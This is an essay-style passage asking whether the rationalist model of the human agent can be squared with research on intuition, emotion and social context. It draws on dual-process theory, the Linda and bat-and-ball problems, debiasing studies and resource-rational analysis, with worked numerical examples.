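# Can a rationalist model of the human agent be reconciled with findings on intuition, emotion and social context?

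## The rationalist model of the agent and the findings against it

In the rationalist model of the human agent, individuals reach judgements and choices by reasoning consciously and consistently from their beliefs and preferences. Economists use versions of it to predict what people will buy and how firms will set prices. Philosophers use it to say what a reasonable choice would be, and moral psychologists long relied on it to explain how people tell right from wrong. Engineers now build it into AI systems that infer people's wishes from their behaviour. Over the past half-century, though, experimental psychologists have collected much evidence that judgement is often quick and intuitive, and that emotion and other people influence it. Whether the model can be reconciled with this evidence depends on which part of the model is at issue and what it is used for.

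### Three claims in one picture

The rationalist model combines three claims, and a person could accept or reject each one separately. The first is that people choose consistently, by weighing how good each outcome is against how likely it is. The second is that conscious reasoning causes their judgements. The third is that the individual is the right unit of explanation.

The claim about choice has a precise form. It holds that people pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of an option, computed by weighting the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. For an act a, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula

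EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

where o is a possible outcome, Pₐ(o) is the probability of that outcome if the person does a, U(o) is a number for how much she prefers it (its utility), and Σ is an instruction to add up the products for all the outcomes.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Getting wet is worth 0 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with her hands free 10.

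| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. Now suppose the same three outcomes are worth 2, 4 and 8 to her. She still ranks them in the same order, but taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4, so she should leave it. Applying the theory therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another for a person, as well as how she ranks them.

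It also requires her beliefs and preferences to be consistent. A walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 has incoherent beliefs, and someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that no set of utilities can represent. The formula requires only this sort of consistency. Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money, so a person who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly can maximise expected utility just as well as a miser can. The formula also does not imply that anybody does the calculation, so a walker who takes her umbrella out of habit may satisfy it.

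The claim that conscious reasoning causes judgement is therefore an additional and much bolder one. The clearest examples come from moral psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, held that feelings may enter a moral decision but that people make the decision by reasoning consciously in ordinary moral language. Haidt (2001) attacked "rationalist models" of this kind in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He defined reasoning as a process that proceeds in steps, at least a few of which the person performs consciously, and this definition is useful to both sides.

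The claim about individuals, which usually goes unstated, is that the agent's beliefs, preferences and judgment all lie within her own mind. Other people can inform her or be objects of her concern, but they do none of her judging for her. Haidt found a consensus of this sort among moral psychologists, who treated morality as a set of standards that each child works out for herself. The claim about individuals is compatible with complete selflessness, although it is easily mistaken for a claim that people are selfish.

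### Describing, predicting and advising

People also put the model to different uses, and a finding that ruins it for one may leave the others alone.

When the rationalist model is used to describe how people think, it is true only if they form judgements by reasoning from beliefs and preferences. Evidence about mental processes can therefore refute it directly.

The economist Milton Friedman defended a less demanding use of the model. In the 1950s he argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. He noted that the leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each were trying to catch as much sunlight as it could, though leaves have no intentions. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion. He may say that he just figures out each shot, but his answer doesn't affect how well the equations predict it. Firms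 likewise behave as if they were maximising their returns. Friedman expected this whatever their owners were thinking, because firms that stray too far from maximising returns lose money and close.

Some critics underrate this defence, but it applies to fewer cases than its users sometimes assume. Friedman insisted that a theory needs rules for where it can be used. The law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. He also granted that a theory that succeeds for one purpose may fail for another. A shop may be able to forecast sales without knowing how its customers think, but someone trying to talk a customer out of a ruinous loan needs to know, because the argument has to address whatever produced the decision.

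Finally, the model can serve as a standard for how people ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but this does not settle whether people should follow it, just as frequent mistakes in long division do not discredit arithmetic. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the standard a minimal account of rationality, since it requires a person's attitudes to cohere but does not require her values to be good or her beliefs reasonable. Even someone who is certain that pigeons are spying on him can fully meet this standard if his attitudes are coherent.

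Different findings therefore count against different uses of the model. If the billiard player turns out to do no mathematics, the description is false, but the predictions are as good as before. If people's choices depart from the formula in a regular way, the predictions also fail, at least in that setting, but the standard is unaffected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists challenges to the standard itself. Infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk all challenge the claim that expected utility theory captures all rational preferences. These are arguments about what reason permits, so a philosopher could make them even if everyone obeyed the formula.

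Haidt's claim that reasoning rarely causes moral judgement is about how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cites work showing that moral intuitions often lead to bad results in public policy. But the two questions aren't entirely separate. If no human brain could meet a standard, it seems odd to blame anyone for falling short of it, and one might then ask for a standard that brains can meet.

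### The bat and the ball

An arithmetic puzzle has become the usual way to introduce intuition and deliberation. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of ten cents. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat, at a dollar more, would cost $1.10, and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and together they cost 2x + 1.00. That total must equal 1.10, so x = 0.05, which means the ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

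The answer of ten cents is an intuition, a judgement that arrives quickly and without steps the person can report. Working out the answer of five cents usually takes deliberation, which is slow, effortful thinking that uses working memory, the small mental store that holds whatever a person is attending to. Psychologists also call these two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Theories that explain thinking by the interplay of the two are known as dual-process theories. Evans (2008) surveyed the many theories of this kind in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*. He found wide agreement on the contrast between fast, automatic thinking and slow, conscious thinking, but good reason to doubt that each kind belongs to a single system in the brain.

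Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the puzzle with two others that also prompt a quick wrong answer, and gave the three-question test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. A third of them got all three questions wrong and only 17% got all three right. He had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. In written answers, people had often crossed out 10 and put 5 next to it, but never the reverse. Those who answered ten cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered five cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do far better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no wrong answer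 comes quickly to mind.

People seem to reach the answer of ten cents through a heuristic, a simple rule of judgement that ignores part of the available information. Here they subtract the smaller figure from the larger and ignore the word "more". People keep using rules like this because they usually work. If the bat cost a dollar, subtraction would give the right price for the ball. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, a paper on how people know when to stop and think, describes such shortcuts as typically well calibrated and adds that checking them every time would be a burden.

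This error is a bias, meaning a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct judgement. The wrong answers cluster at ten cents, whereas random errors would scatter evenly around the correct answer of five. The standard here is arithmetic, which is beyond dispute. In matters of taste or morality, people disagree about the standard itself, so it is much harder to say who is biased.

Failing to stop and think does not seem to fully explain why people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tested that explanation in 59 studies published in 2023. According to an economics blog's account of them, *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), 13% of people in a control group found the answer. A warning that many people miss the problem raised this to 23%. A hint that the answer was not ten cents added between 17 and 23 percentage points, but many people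 still failed. In a survey that asked respondents to consider whether the answer might be five cents, 31% got it right.

An inability to subtract does not explain the errors. When the researchers told people that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, hardly anyone thought that the prices differed by $100. But three-quarters of the people who had just reached those prices themselves, while solving a version of the puzzle, tried to argue that they did, according to *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from CUHK Business School, part of Meyer's own university. Time pressure cut the success rate sharply, while encouraging people to take longer did little to raise it. Most people who solve the problem therefore seem to need deliberation, but deliberation alone is not enough.

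The puzzle is also a slightly awkward example of intuition. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that many people know they got ten cents by subtracting, so the answer is quick and tempting but not entirely unconscious.

### Repair or replacement

The rationalist model has to account for broader findings on intuition, emotion and social context. Evans reports that unconscious processes can control people's behaviour without their knowledge, and that people often use conscious reasoning to invent explanations for it afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. They found that how much the sight of an act would bother people predicted their moral verdicts better than any harm they saw in it. Haidt also cites an experiment in which people who expected to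 discuss an issue with a partner shifted their opinions towards the partner's known view before the conversation began.

None of these findings by itself refutes the claim about consistent choice. An intuitive judgement can be consistent, an emotion may reflect how much something matters to a person, and agreeing with a partner can be a sensible way to keep the peace. Defenders of the model can therefore accommodate such findings easily, but the danger is that they could accommodate any finding in the same way.

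Suppose the walker leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked. A determined defender of the model can say that she must have liked getting wet. Raising the value of getting wet from 0 to 12 gives leaving the umbrella an expected utility of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.2, compared with 5 for taking it. This explanation is worthless, because adjusting the values after the choice would also have "explained" the opposite choice.

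To count as a repair, a revised model must pass a stricter test. It must keep the idea that what people do depends on what is worth doing, given what they believe. It must make predictions that could fail. And it must not redescribe every finding as rational after the fact by adding a new preference or disincentive whenever the old ones give the wrong answer. A theory that drops the link between action and what is worth doing is a replacement, even if it is a good theory. A repaired model can give up conscious reasoning, and even the self-contained individual, and still pass. Kohlberg might well have felt that such a repair discarded the best part of the model, but it keeps the link to beliefs and values that people need to explain an action by its purpose.

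Suppose the walker carries an umbrella whenever her colleagues do. She may take their umbrellas as evidence of rain, in which case she should stop copying them once she has a forecast she trusts completely. Or she may dislike looking foolish, in which case she should stop when nobody can see her. Either explanation would reconcile her behaviour with the rationalist model, and either could turn out to be wrong. If she goes on copying her colleagues under a cloudless sky, alone, with nothing to gain by it, then a simple tendency to copy explains this behaviour better than the rationalist model does.

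The same test applies to the bat-and-ball problem. Perhaps people settle for ten cents because a full check takes effort, little depends on the answer, and ten cents seems close enough on a rough check. This explanation still ties their behaviour to what is worth doing, and it implies that people should do better when the tempting answer is further from the truth. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* reports that they do. As Meyer and Frederick shrank the difference between the two prices, which put the subtraction answer further off, people slowed down and their success rate rose from 14% to 57%. But when the researchers told about a thousand people that the answer was five cents and asked them to enter it, only 77% did. Typing a number one has just read takes almost no effort. A defender of the model might say that the other 23% were not paying attention, which is quite possible in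 a survey, but she would need a separate measure of attention to show it. Without one, the claim that reading the question was too much trouble for them is no better supported than the claim that the walker enjoyed the rain.

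## First view: the model is the right standard and intuition is a source of error

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky spent much of the 1970s collecting errors of this kind. In their research programme, known as heuristics and biases, they compared people's quick judgements with the rules of probability and rational choice, and used the systematic errors to work out which heuristics people rely on. They concluded that the rationalist model is the right standard for how people should think, even though it doesn't describe how they do. Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, two psychologists of reasoning, later studied when people catch a mistake by deliberating and when they don't. On this view, the findings are a reason to teach people the model's rules rather than to change those rules.

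### Linda

The programme's best-known problem is about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, clever and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put this choice to 142 undergraduates, and 85% picked the feminist bank teller. That can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 out of 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 of them can be feminist bank tellers. For any A and B,

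P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called a violation of this rule the conjunction fallacy. They chose the rule because it is about the simplest law of probability and holds whatever anyone believes about Linda. People with different information can reasonably disagree about how likely she is to work in a bank, but no information could make the narrower description more probable than the broader one. If people break this rule, nobody should expect them to obey the more complicated principles that presuppose it, such as maximising expected utility.

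People seem to answer by judging how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group. Adding feminism to the description increases the resemblance even though it makes the group smaller. In a version with eight statements about Linda, some participants ranked the statements by probability and others ranked them by resemblance. The two average rankings correlated at 0.98. In that version, 89% of students with no training in statistics committed the fallacy, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science.

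Tversky and Kahneman then tried hard to make the error go away.

| Version of the problem | People | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same ratings, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
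| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Medical expertise did not prevent this error either. Doctors considered a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. They tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they broke the rule 91% of the time on average.

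A small change of wording helped much more with a different question. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. People can evidently use the rule when the wording helps them picture the groups.

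### The same epidemic, described twice

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% preferred A.

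A second group read that 400 people would die under programme C, and that programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C is the same as A, and D is the same as B, but only 22% chose C.

Expected utility theory permits either choice. The gamble saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600), so which programme someone prefers depends on how much they value the first 200 lives compared with the other 400. But no way of assigning utilities to the number of survivors can make both A better than B and D better than C.

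Each student read only one of the two descriptions, so no individual contradicted himself. When Stanovich and his colleague Richard West later gave both descriptions to the same people, most of them answered consistently. This makes the effect look weaker, but it fits the first view quite well, because it suggests that people mostly choose as the standard requires when they can compare the two descriptions.

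### How a wrong answer gets through

The process begins when a question brings an intuitive answer to mind. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman attributes many biases to attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, when asked how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, they answer how much she resembles one. The easier answer becomes their judgement unless they override it.

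She then checks the default. She may do so carefully if she notices a problem, has been told to reason strictly, or tends to double-check things. But often the check is casual and she accepts the default.

If she does stop it, she has to hold the first answer back while she works out another. Evans and Stanovich (2013) associate this stage with working memory and the ability to think hypothetically. In the Linda problem, she might imagine all the bank tellers who fit Linda's description and see that only some of them are feminists.

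She can still fail at this point if she doesn't know the relevant rule or doesn't realise that it settles the matter. When Tversky and Kahneman interviewed their subjects, even those without training had generally noticed that one group contained the other, but they hadn't treated this as decisive. One subject, after accepting the rule, explained that he thought he was only being asked for his opinion.

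Evans calls theories of this kind default-interventionist. He contrasts them with theories in which intuition and deliberation run side by side and compete. Whether intuition comes before deliberation is an empirical question that psychologists still debate.

Stanovich adds that people can fail to override an intuition either because they lack the mental capacity to suppress the first answer and compute a better one, or because they have the capacity but are not disposed to use it. He found that measures of people's disposition to think critically help to predict who solves reasoning problems, even after allowing for cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring those figures shows that intelligence statistically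 accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation in performance.

Rationality is not cleanly separate from intelligence. Burgoyne et al. (2021) point out in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that rationality might appear to be just a part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, because tests of rationality usually consist of such problems.

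Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk" is logically valid, but many people reject it because whales don't walk. One finding about this bias supports Stanovich's distinction but casts doubt on another of his claims, that more able people are better at setting such beliefs aside. Evans reports that more able people reason more logically overall, but that the believability of a conclusion sways them as much as it does others. He suggests that they may deliberate no more often than other people, but do it better when they do.

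### What training achieves

If people go wrong because they lack rules or check carelessly, teaching should help. According to *Debiasing Decisions*, early attempts had little success, so researchers concentrated on incentives and on changing how they presented decisions. The paper reports two experiments in which a single session with a computer game or an instructional video reduced several biases, with medium to large effects.

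Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, brought together 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press statement about debiasing research at the university, boldly states that training can reverse erroneous thinking. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by researchers in the field, reports more cautiously that some approaches showed real promise. Educational games worked better than lectures, and teaching students about several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. Students seemed to benefit most when they made decisions themselves and immediately found out where they had gone wrong.

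People rarely face problems like the Linda problem outside a classroom, so it matters a great deal whether the gains from training carry over to new tasks. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Eleven studies of games and videos retested people after a delay, and most found that the benefits of the games had lasted. However, only one study of lasting effects also tested for transfer to other contexts, and it found some signs of it.

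A field test gives better evidence. In it, 290 graduate students on three professional programmes each had one training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told that it measured their bias. The timetable determined whether they did the case before or after the training. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since students were not randomly assigned to them. But the students had no obvious reason to connect the case with the training, so they were probably not just showing the experimenters what they had learned.

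Training can therefore bring people closer to the standard on particular biases, sometimes in settings that look nothing like the lesson. But this falls far short of making all of a person's beliefs and preferences consistent. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that a coherent set of beliefs underlies people's errors.

### Rationality as a practice

The online community around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009, turned this view into a programme of self-improvement. Its members study biases to catch them in their own thinking. They hope to make better decisions about everything from careers to philosophy, and many treat the rules of probability and expected utility as the standard to aim for. An introduction to dual-process theory on the site justifies much of this effort with evidence that people can sometimes avoid a bias if they hear about it in advance.

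A warning helped only a little with the bat-and-ball problem, and the research on students suggests that hearing about biases does less good than practice with immediate feedback. The community's ambition therefore has some support, but reading essays about biases is probably one of the weaker ways to pursue it. Some readers of the introduction drew a slightly different lesson. Using Haidt's image of the conscious mind as a rider on an elephant, they suggested that people should both train their intuitions, so as to need less willpower, and listen to them more.

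### Who made the mistake?

All of this assumes that the experimenters scored the answers correctly. Many critics think that people gave sensible answers to a different question. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions only what is relevant. Someone who sees "bank teller" listed next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and on that reading there is no fallacy. The same objection applies to the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved and possibly more, whereas "400 people will die" does not suggest that any of the 400 might be saved.

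Kahneman complained that critics like these recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists", but he and Tversky did test their objection. The "whether or not" wording, which rules out the alternative reading, reduced the rate of the fallacy from 82% to 57%, so misreading may well explain some of the original answers but can't easily explain the rest. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood the symptoms, 60 said they had not taken the listing of one symptom to mean that others were absent.

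The most convincing test did not mention probability. Students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they bet on appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. With real money at stake, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because green was the more likely colour.

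Stanovich replied to the critics by comparing the people who gave each answer. He reasoned that if the alternative reading of a problem were the more intelligent one, abler people should adopt it more often. He and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students, and 81% committed the fallacy. Those students scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admissions test, than the students who avoided it. Students who answered the disease problem consistently also had higher scores.

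This is good evidence but not conclusive. The SAT rewards people for reading questions as the examiner intends, so high scorers might take the Linda problem literally even if that were an odd way to read it. Higher measured ability also sometimes goes with a nonstandard answer. Stanovich and West told students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The students who answered more than 90% had higher measured ability than those who answered less than 10%.

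Stanovich and West took results like this as a possible sign that the standard rule does not suit the problem. But the problem specifies a random choice, and 2% follows from simple counting. It seems more likely that able people can share a mistake, and if so, their agreement is a rather weak guide to the right standard. The case against the majority's answer to the Linda problem is stronger than an argument from such agreement, because it rests on the fact that a group cannot be smaller than a part of itself.

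## Second view: intuition is a sound use of limited computation

Classical decision theory, read strictly, requires a person to bet any sum of money that the millionth digit of π is 5. This is true and follows from mathematics she may already know, so by the first view's standard she should not hesitate. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, repeats this old example to show how demanding the standard is. Most people would rather decline the bet than do the calculation, and it seems odd to call that a bias.

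Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a mind rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. They argue that such a mind may produce many of the errors described in the heuristics-and-biases literature. This view, known as resource rationality, draws partly on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that sensible ways of deciding must suit the mind's limits. It draws more on artificial intelligence, where engineers needed programs that would act well in real time on slow machines. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) develops the approach at book length.

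### The best procedure a brain can afford

In its simplest form, the value of a way of thinking is V = U − C, where U is how well things go for someone who thinks that way and C is what the thinking costs her. Lieder and Griffiths use this to define the best procedure for a single judgement or decision. Slightly simplified, their formula is

h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), taken over all h in H

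Here h is a mental procedure, such as a rule of thumb or a long calculation, and H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can run. u(result) is the utility of the judgement the procedure produces. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes, how much of her mind it occupies, and what else she could have done with both. E is an average weighted by probability, and argmax picks the procedure that makes the expression in brackets largest.

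The first term is ordinary expected utility. When a critic asked why anyone should accept the new standard, Lieder and Griffiths answered that the old one justifies it, because a resource-rational mind serves a person as well over her lifetime as any mind her brain could support. The view therefore repairs the rationalist model rather than replacing it.

Expected utility theory is a standard for evaluating acts, but this repair turns it into a standard for evaluating procedures, and a good procedure will sometimes give a wrong answer. People who judge by resemblance that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller are still mistaken about Linda. But they may have been right to rely on resemblance, if it usually serves them well and a careful check usually isn't worth the effort. Lieder and Griffiths suggest reserving the word "bias" for departures from resource rationality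 rather than from logic or probability theory. That seems a mistake, because people would then have no convenient word for a judgement that is predictably false but takes little effort.

People don't have to solve the formula in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already and left people with simple procedures to use. They contrast resource rationality with an older economic theory in which a shopper weighs the time and effort of visiting another shop against the money she might save there. That theory accounts for the effort of gathering information. Resource rationality also accounts for the effort of thinking about it, so it distinguishes a shopper who imagines every situation in which she might use each product from one who only compares price tags.

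Icard describes a mail-sorting machine from the computing literature that shows how fast and slow procedures can work together. The machine has to read the postcode on each parcel before the next one arrives, and it has several programs for this, some quick and rough, others slow and accurate. If it knows exactly how long it has, it should run the most accurate program that will finish in time. If parcels arrive at unpredictable times, it can do better by running a quick program first and then more accurate ones, so that it always has some answer ready. A person who gets a quick intuition and then perhaps improves on it by deliberating behaves rather like the machine in this second case. She often doesn't know how long she has to think either, so her first answer needn't be a malfunction.

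### When to stop adjusting

People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to their starting points. Someone estimating when George Washington became president might start with 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, realise that this is too early, and adjust upwards, but stop before reaching the correct year, 1789. Psychologists call this the anchoring bias, and the usual explanation is that people think too little.

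An invented example shows how it can be right to stop adjusting an estimate before it reaches the truth. Suppose an estimate starts 100 units from the truth, and each adjustment removes 20% of the remaining error. After n adjustments, the error is 100 × 0.8ⁿ. If each unit of error lowers the score by one point, the next adjustment raises it by 20 × 0.8ⁿ points. Another adjustment is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the points deducted for making it.

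| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost at 2 points each | Total cost at 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 30.6 | 63.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 41.2 | 101.2 |

At 2 points per adjustment, the eleventh is worth about 2.1 points and a twelfth would be worth only 1.7, so the person should stop after 11, with an error of about 8.6. At 5 points per adjustment, she should stop after 7, with an error of about 21. In both cases her estimate stays on the side of the truth where it started, and an observer who ignored the effort of thinking would call it biased. At 5 points per adjustment, a person who made 20 adjustments to remove the bias would end up slightly worse off than one who made none.

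The model that Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues use for real estimates is less tidy. The mind starts with a first idea, proposes one change after another, and accepts or rejects each with a certain probability. With enough time, it reaches the best inference from the evidence wherever it began, but if it stops sooner, its estimate still partly depends on the starting point.

If this is right, people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for error is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this in two experiments that varied the two penalties separately. Both predictions held, whether people had come up with the starting value themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that many anchoring biases are consistent with an optimal balance of speed and accuracy. The experiments are good evidence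 that people respond to these penalties, but weaker evidence that they respond optimally, because anyone who tries somewhat harder when the effort is more worthwhile would shift in the same directions.

In a second case, a left-hand button wins on 70% of rounds and a right-hand button on the other 30%. Someone who always presses left wins 70% of the time. People tend instead to press each button about as often as it wins, which succeeds on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds. They would do exactly this if they imagined a single round before each choice and pressed whichever button won. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation showing that one imagined round maximizes reward per minute when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. The best number of imagined rounds rises with the stakes, and studies find that people move towards always pressing the better button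 as the money increases.

### Building a model and fixing the costs

Lieder and Griffiths recommend working in five steps. A researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and what a perfect solution would be. She then sets out which mental operations people have available, how much time and effort each one takes, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. Next she works out which procedure best balances accuracy against time and effort, then compares its predictions with people's answers and reaction times. If the two disagree, she revises her account of the problem or of the mind's limits and starts again. She may stop once the predictions are accurate enough, or once she has made a reasonable attempt to get people's limits right, even if people still depart substantially from the model.

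Whether intuition is a sound use of limited computation depends on what a person gives up by thinking longer. In principle, this is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. Nobody can list all the alternatives, so researchers measure something simpler, such as steps of reasoning, items in memory or the energy that brain cells use, and convert it into utility at a fixed rate. Lieder and Griffiths would like researchers to take the mind's limits from independent measurements, such as tests of processing speed or working memory, but researchers often estimate these limits from the same behaviour they want to explain.

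The approach has produced some results that researchers did not build into it. Lieder and his colleagues wrote software that derives the best procedure for a task from a description of the task and the time and effort needed to think about it. They applied it to a game in which players choose between bets and must click on a payoff to see it. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the software produced a rule that researchers had not described before, which is to look only at what each bet pays if the most likely outcome occurs and take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule in the sort of problem where it is best. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the prediction came before the experiment and people could easily have done something else.

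Other studies measure how far people fall short of the optimum. In one study of planning, people balanced good decisions against time spent about 86% as well as possible, although they matched the best strategy on only about 55% of their steps. When people have to say whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than is optimal before answering, which is a problem for both the theory and the popular belief that people rush.

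Lieder and Griffiths would teach people simple procedures that suit the minds they have, or present problems differently so that people's existing procedures work. The first view would instead teach people the rules of probability. Lieder and Griffiths warn, however, that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

### Thinking once and reusing the answer

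People can work out an answer once, store it, and reuse it many times with almost no further computation. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people memorise hypotheses they have come up with and later retrieve them to reason more efficiently about related questions. On this account, some intuitions are the stored results of earlier deliberation, and the person cannot report the steps behind them because she took those steps long ago.

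Researchers who study learning draw a related contrast between two ways of choosing. In model-based choice, a person uses her knowledge of what leads to what, works out the consequences of each option and picks the best. In model-free choice, she relies on a stored value for each action, which summarises how well it has turned out before. The first is planning, and the second is roughly what people mean by habit. A common rule for updating the stored value Q after a reward r is

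new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the value.

For example, a woman might buy breakfast at a bakery every morning. The bakery has a stored value of 10 for her, and a café across the road has a value of 5. Then the baker retires, and his successor's bread is worth 0. If she plans, and somebody tells her about the new baker, she goes to the café the next day. If she acts purely from habit with α = 0.2, the news has no effect. Each bad breakfast lowers the bakery's value by a fifth, to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and then 4.1, so she doesn't switch to the café until the fifth morning.

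Habit looks foolish in this story because the story is set in the week the baker retired. In all the years before that, planning would have led her to the same bakery after more thought. Habit therefore makes sense when circumstances are stable and the same choice comes up often, while planning is worth the effort when things have just changed or a mistake would be serious. There is fairly encouraging evidence that people use habit and planning in this way. Lieder and Griffiths describe studies in which the brain seems to switch between the two in line with a cost-benefit analysis, and one in which people combined them according to how much time they had. They also cite theoretical work in which a mind benefits from having both a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one, which would explain why dual-process theorists keep finding something similar.

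Engineers have built amortisation into machines. In 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A neural network quickly suggested promising moves, and a slower search explored where those moves might lead. The engineers trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected. This improved the network's suggestions, which in turn improved the results of later searches. In effect, the network's quick judgements summarised the results of earlier searches. Even so, the network played much better with the search than without it.

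Amortisation supports trusting an intuition only if the intuition came from earlier reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths expect that people also get procedures from evolution and from copying others, and a person who copies a rule has no guarantee that anyone ever thought it through. Even a carefully reasoned answer can go out of date, as the woman at the bakery finds. However strong her intuition is, it came from her past or her ancestors' past, and she still has to ask whether the present case is similar.

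### Can the costs explain anything?

Suppose someone in the anchoring example stops after three adjustments, with an error of about 51. Her third adjustment removed 12.8 units of error, and a fourth would have removed 10.2, so if each adjustment carries a penalty equal to 11 units of error, she stopped at the right time. Any other stopping point would also be optimal under some penalty. A researcher who sets the penalty after watching the behaviour can therefore make anyone look rational, just as a defender of the old model could by deciding that the walker enjoyed getting wet.

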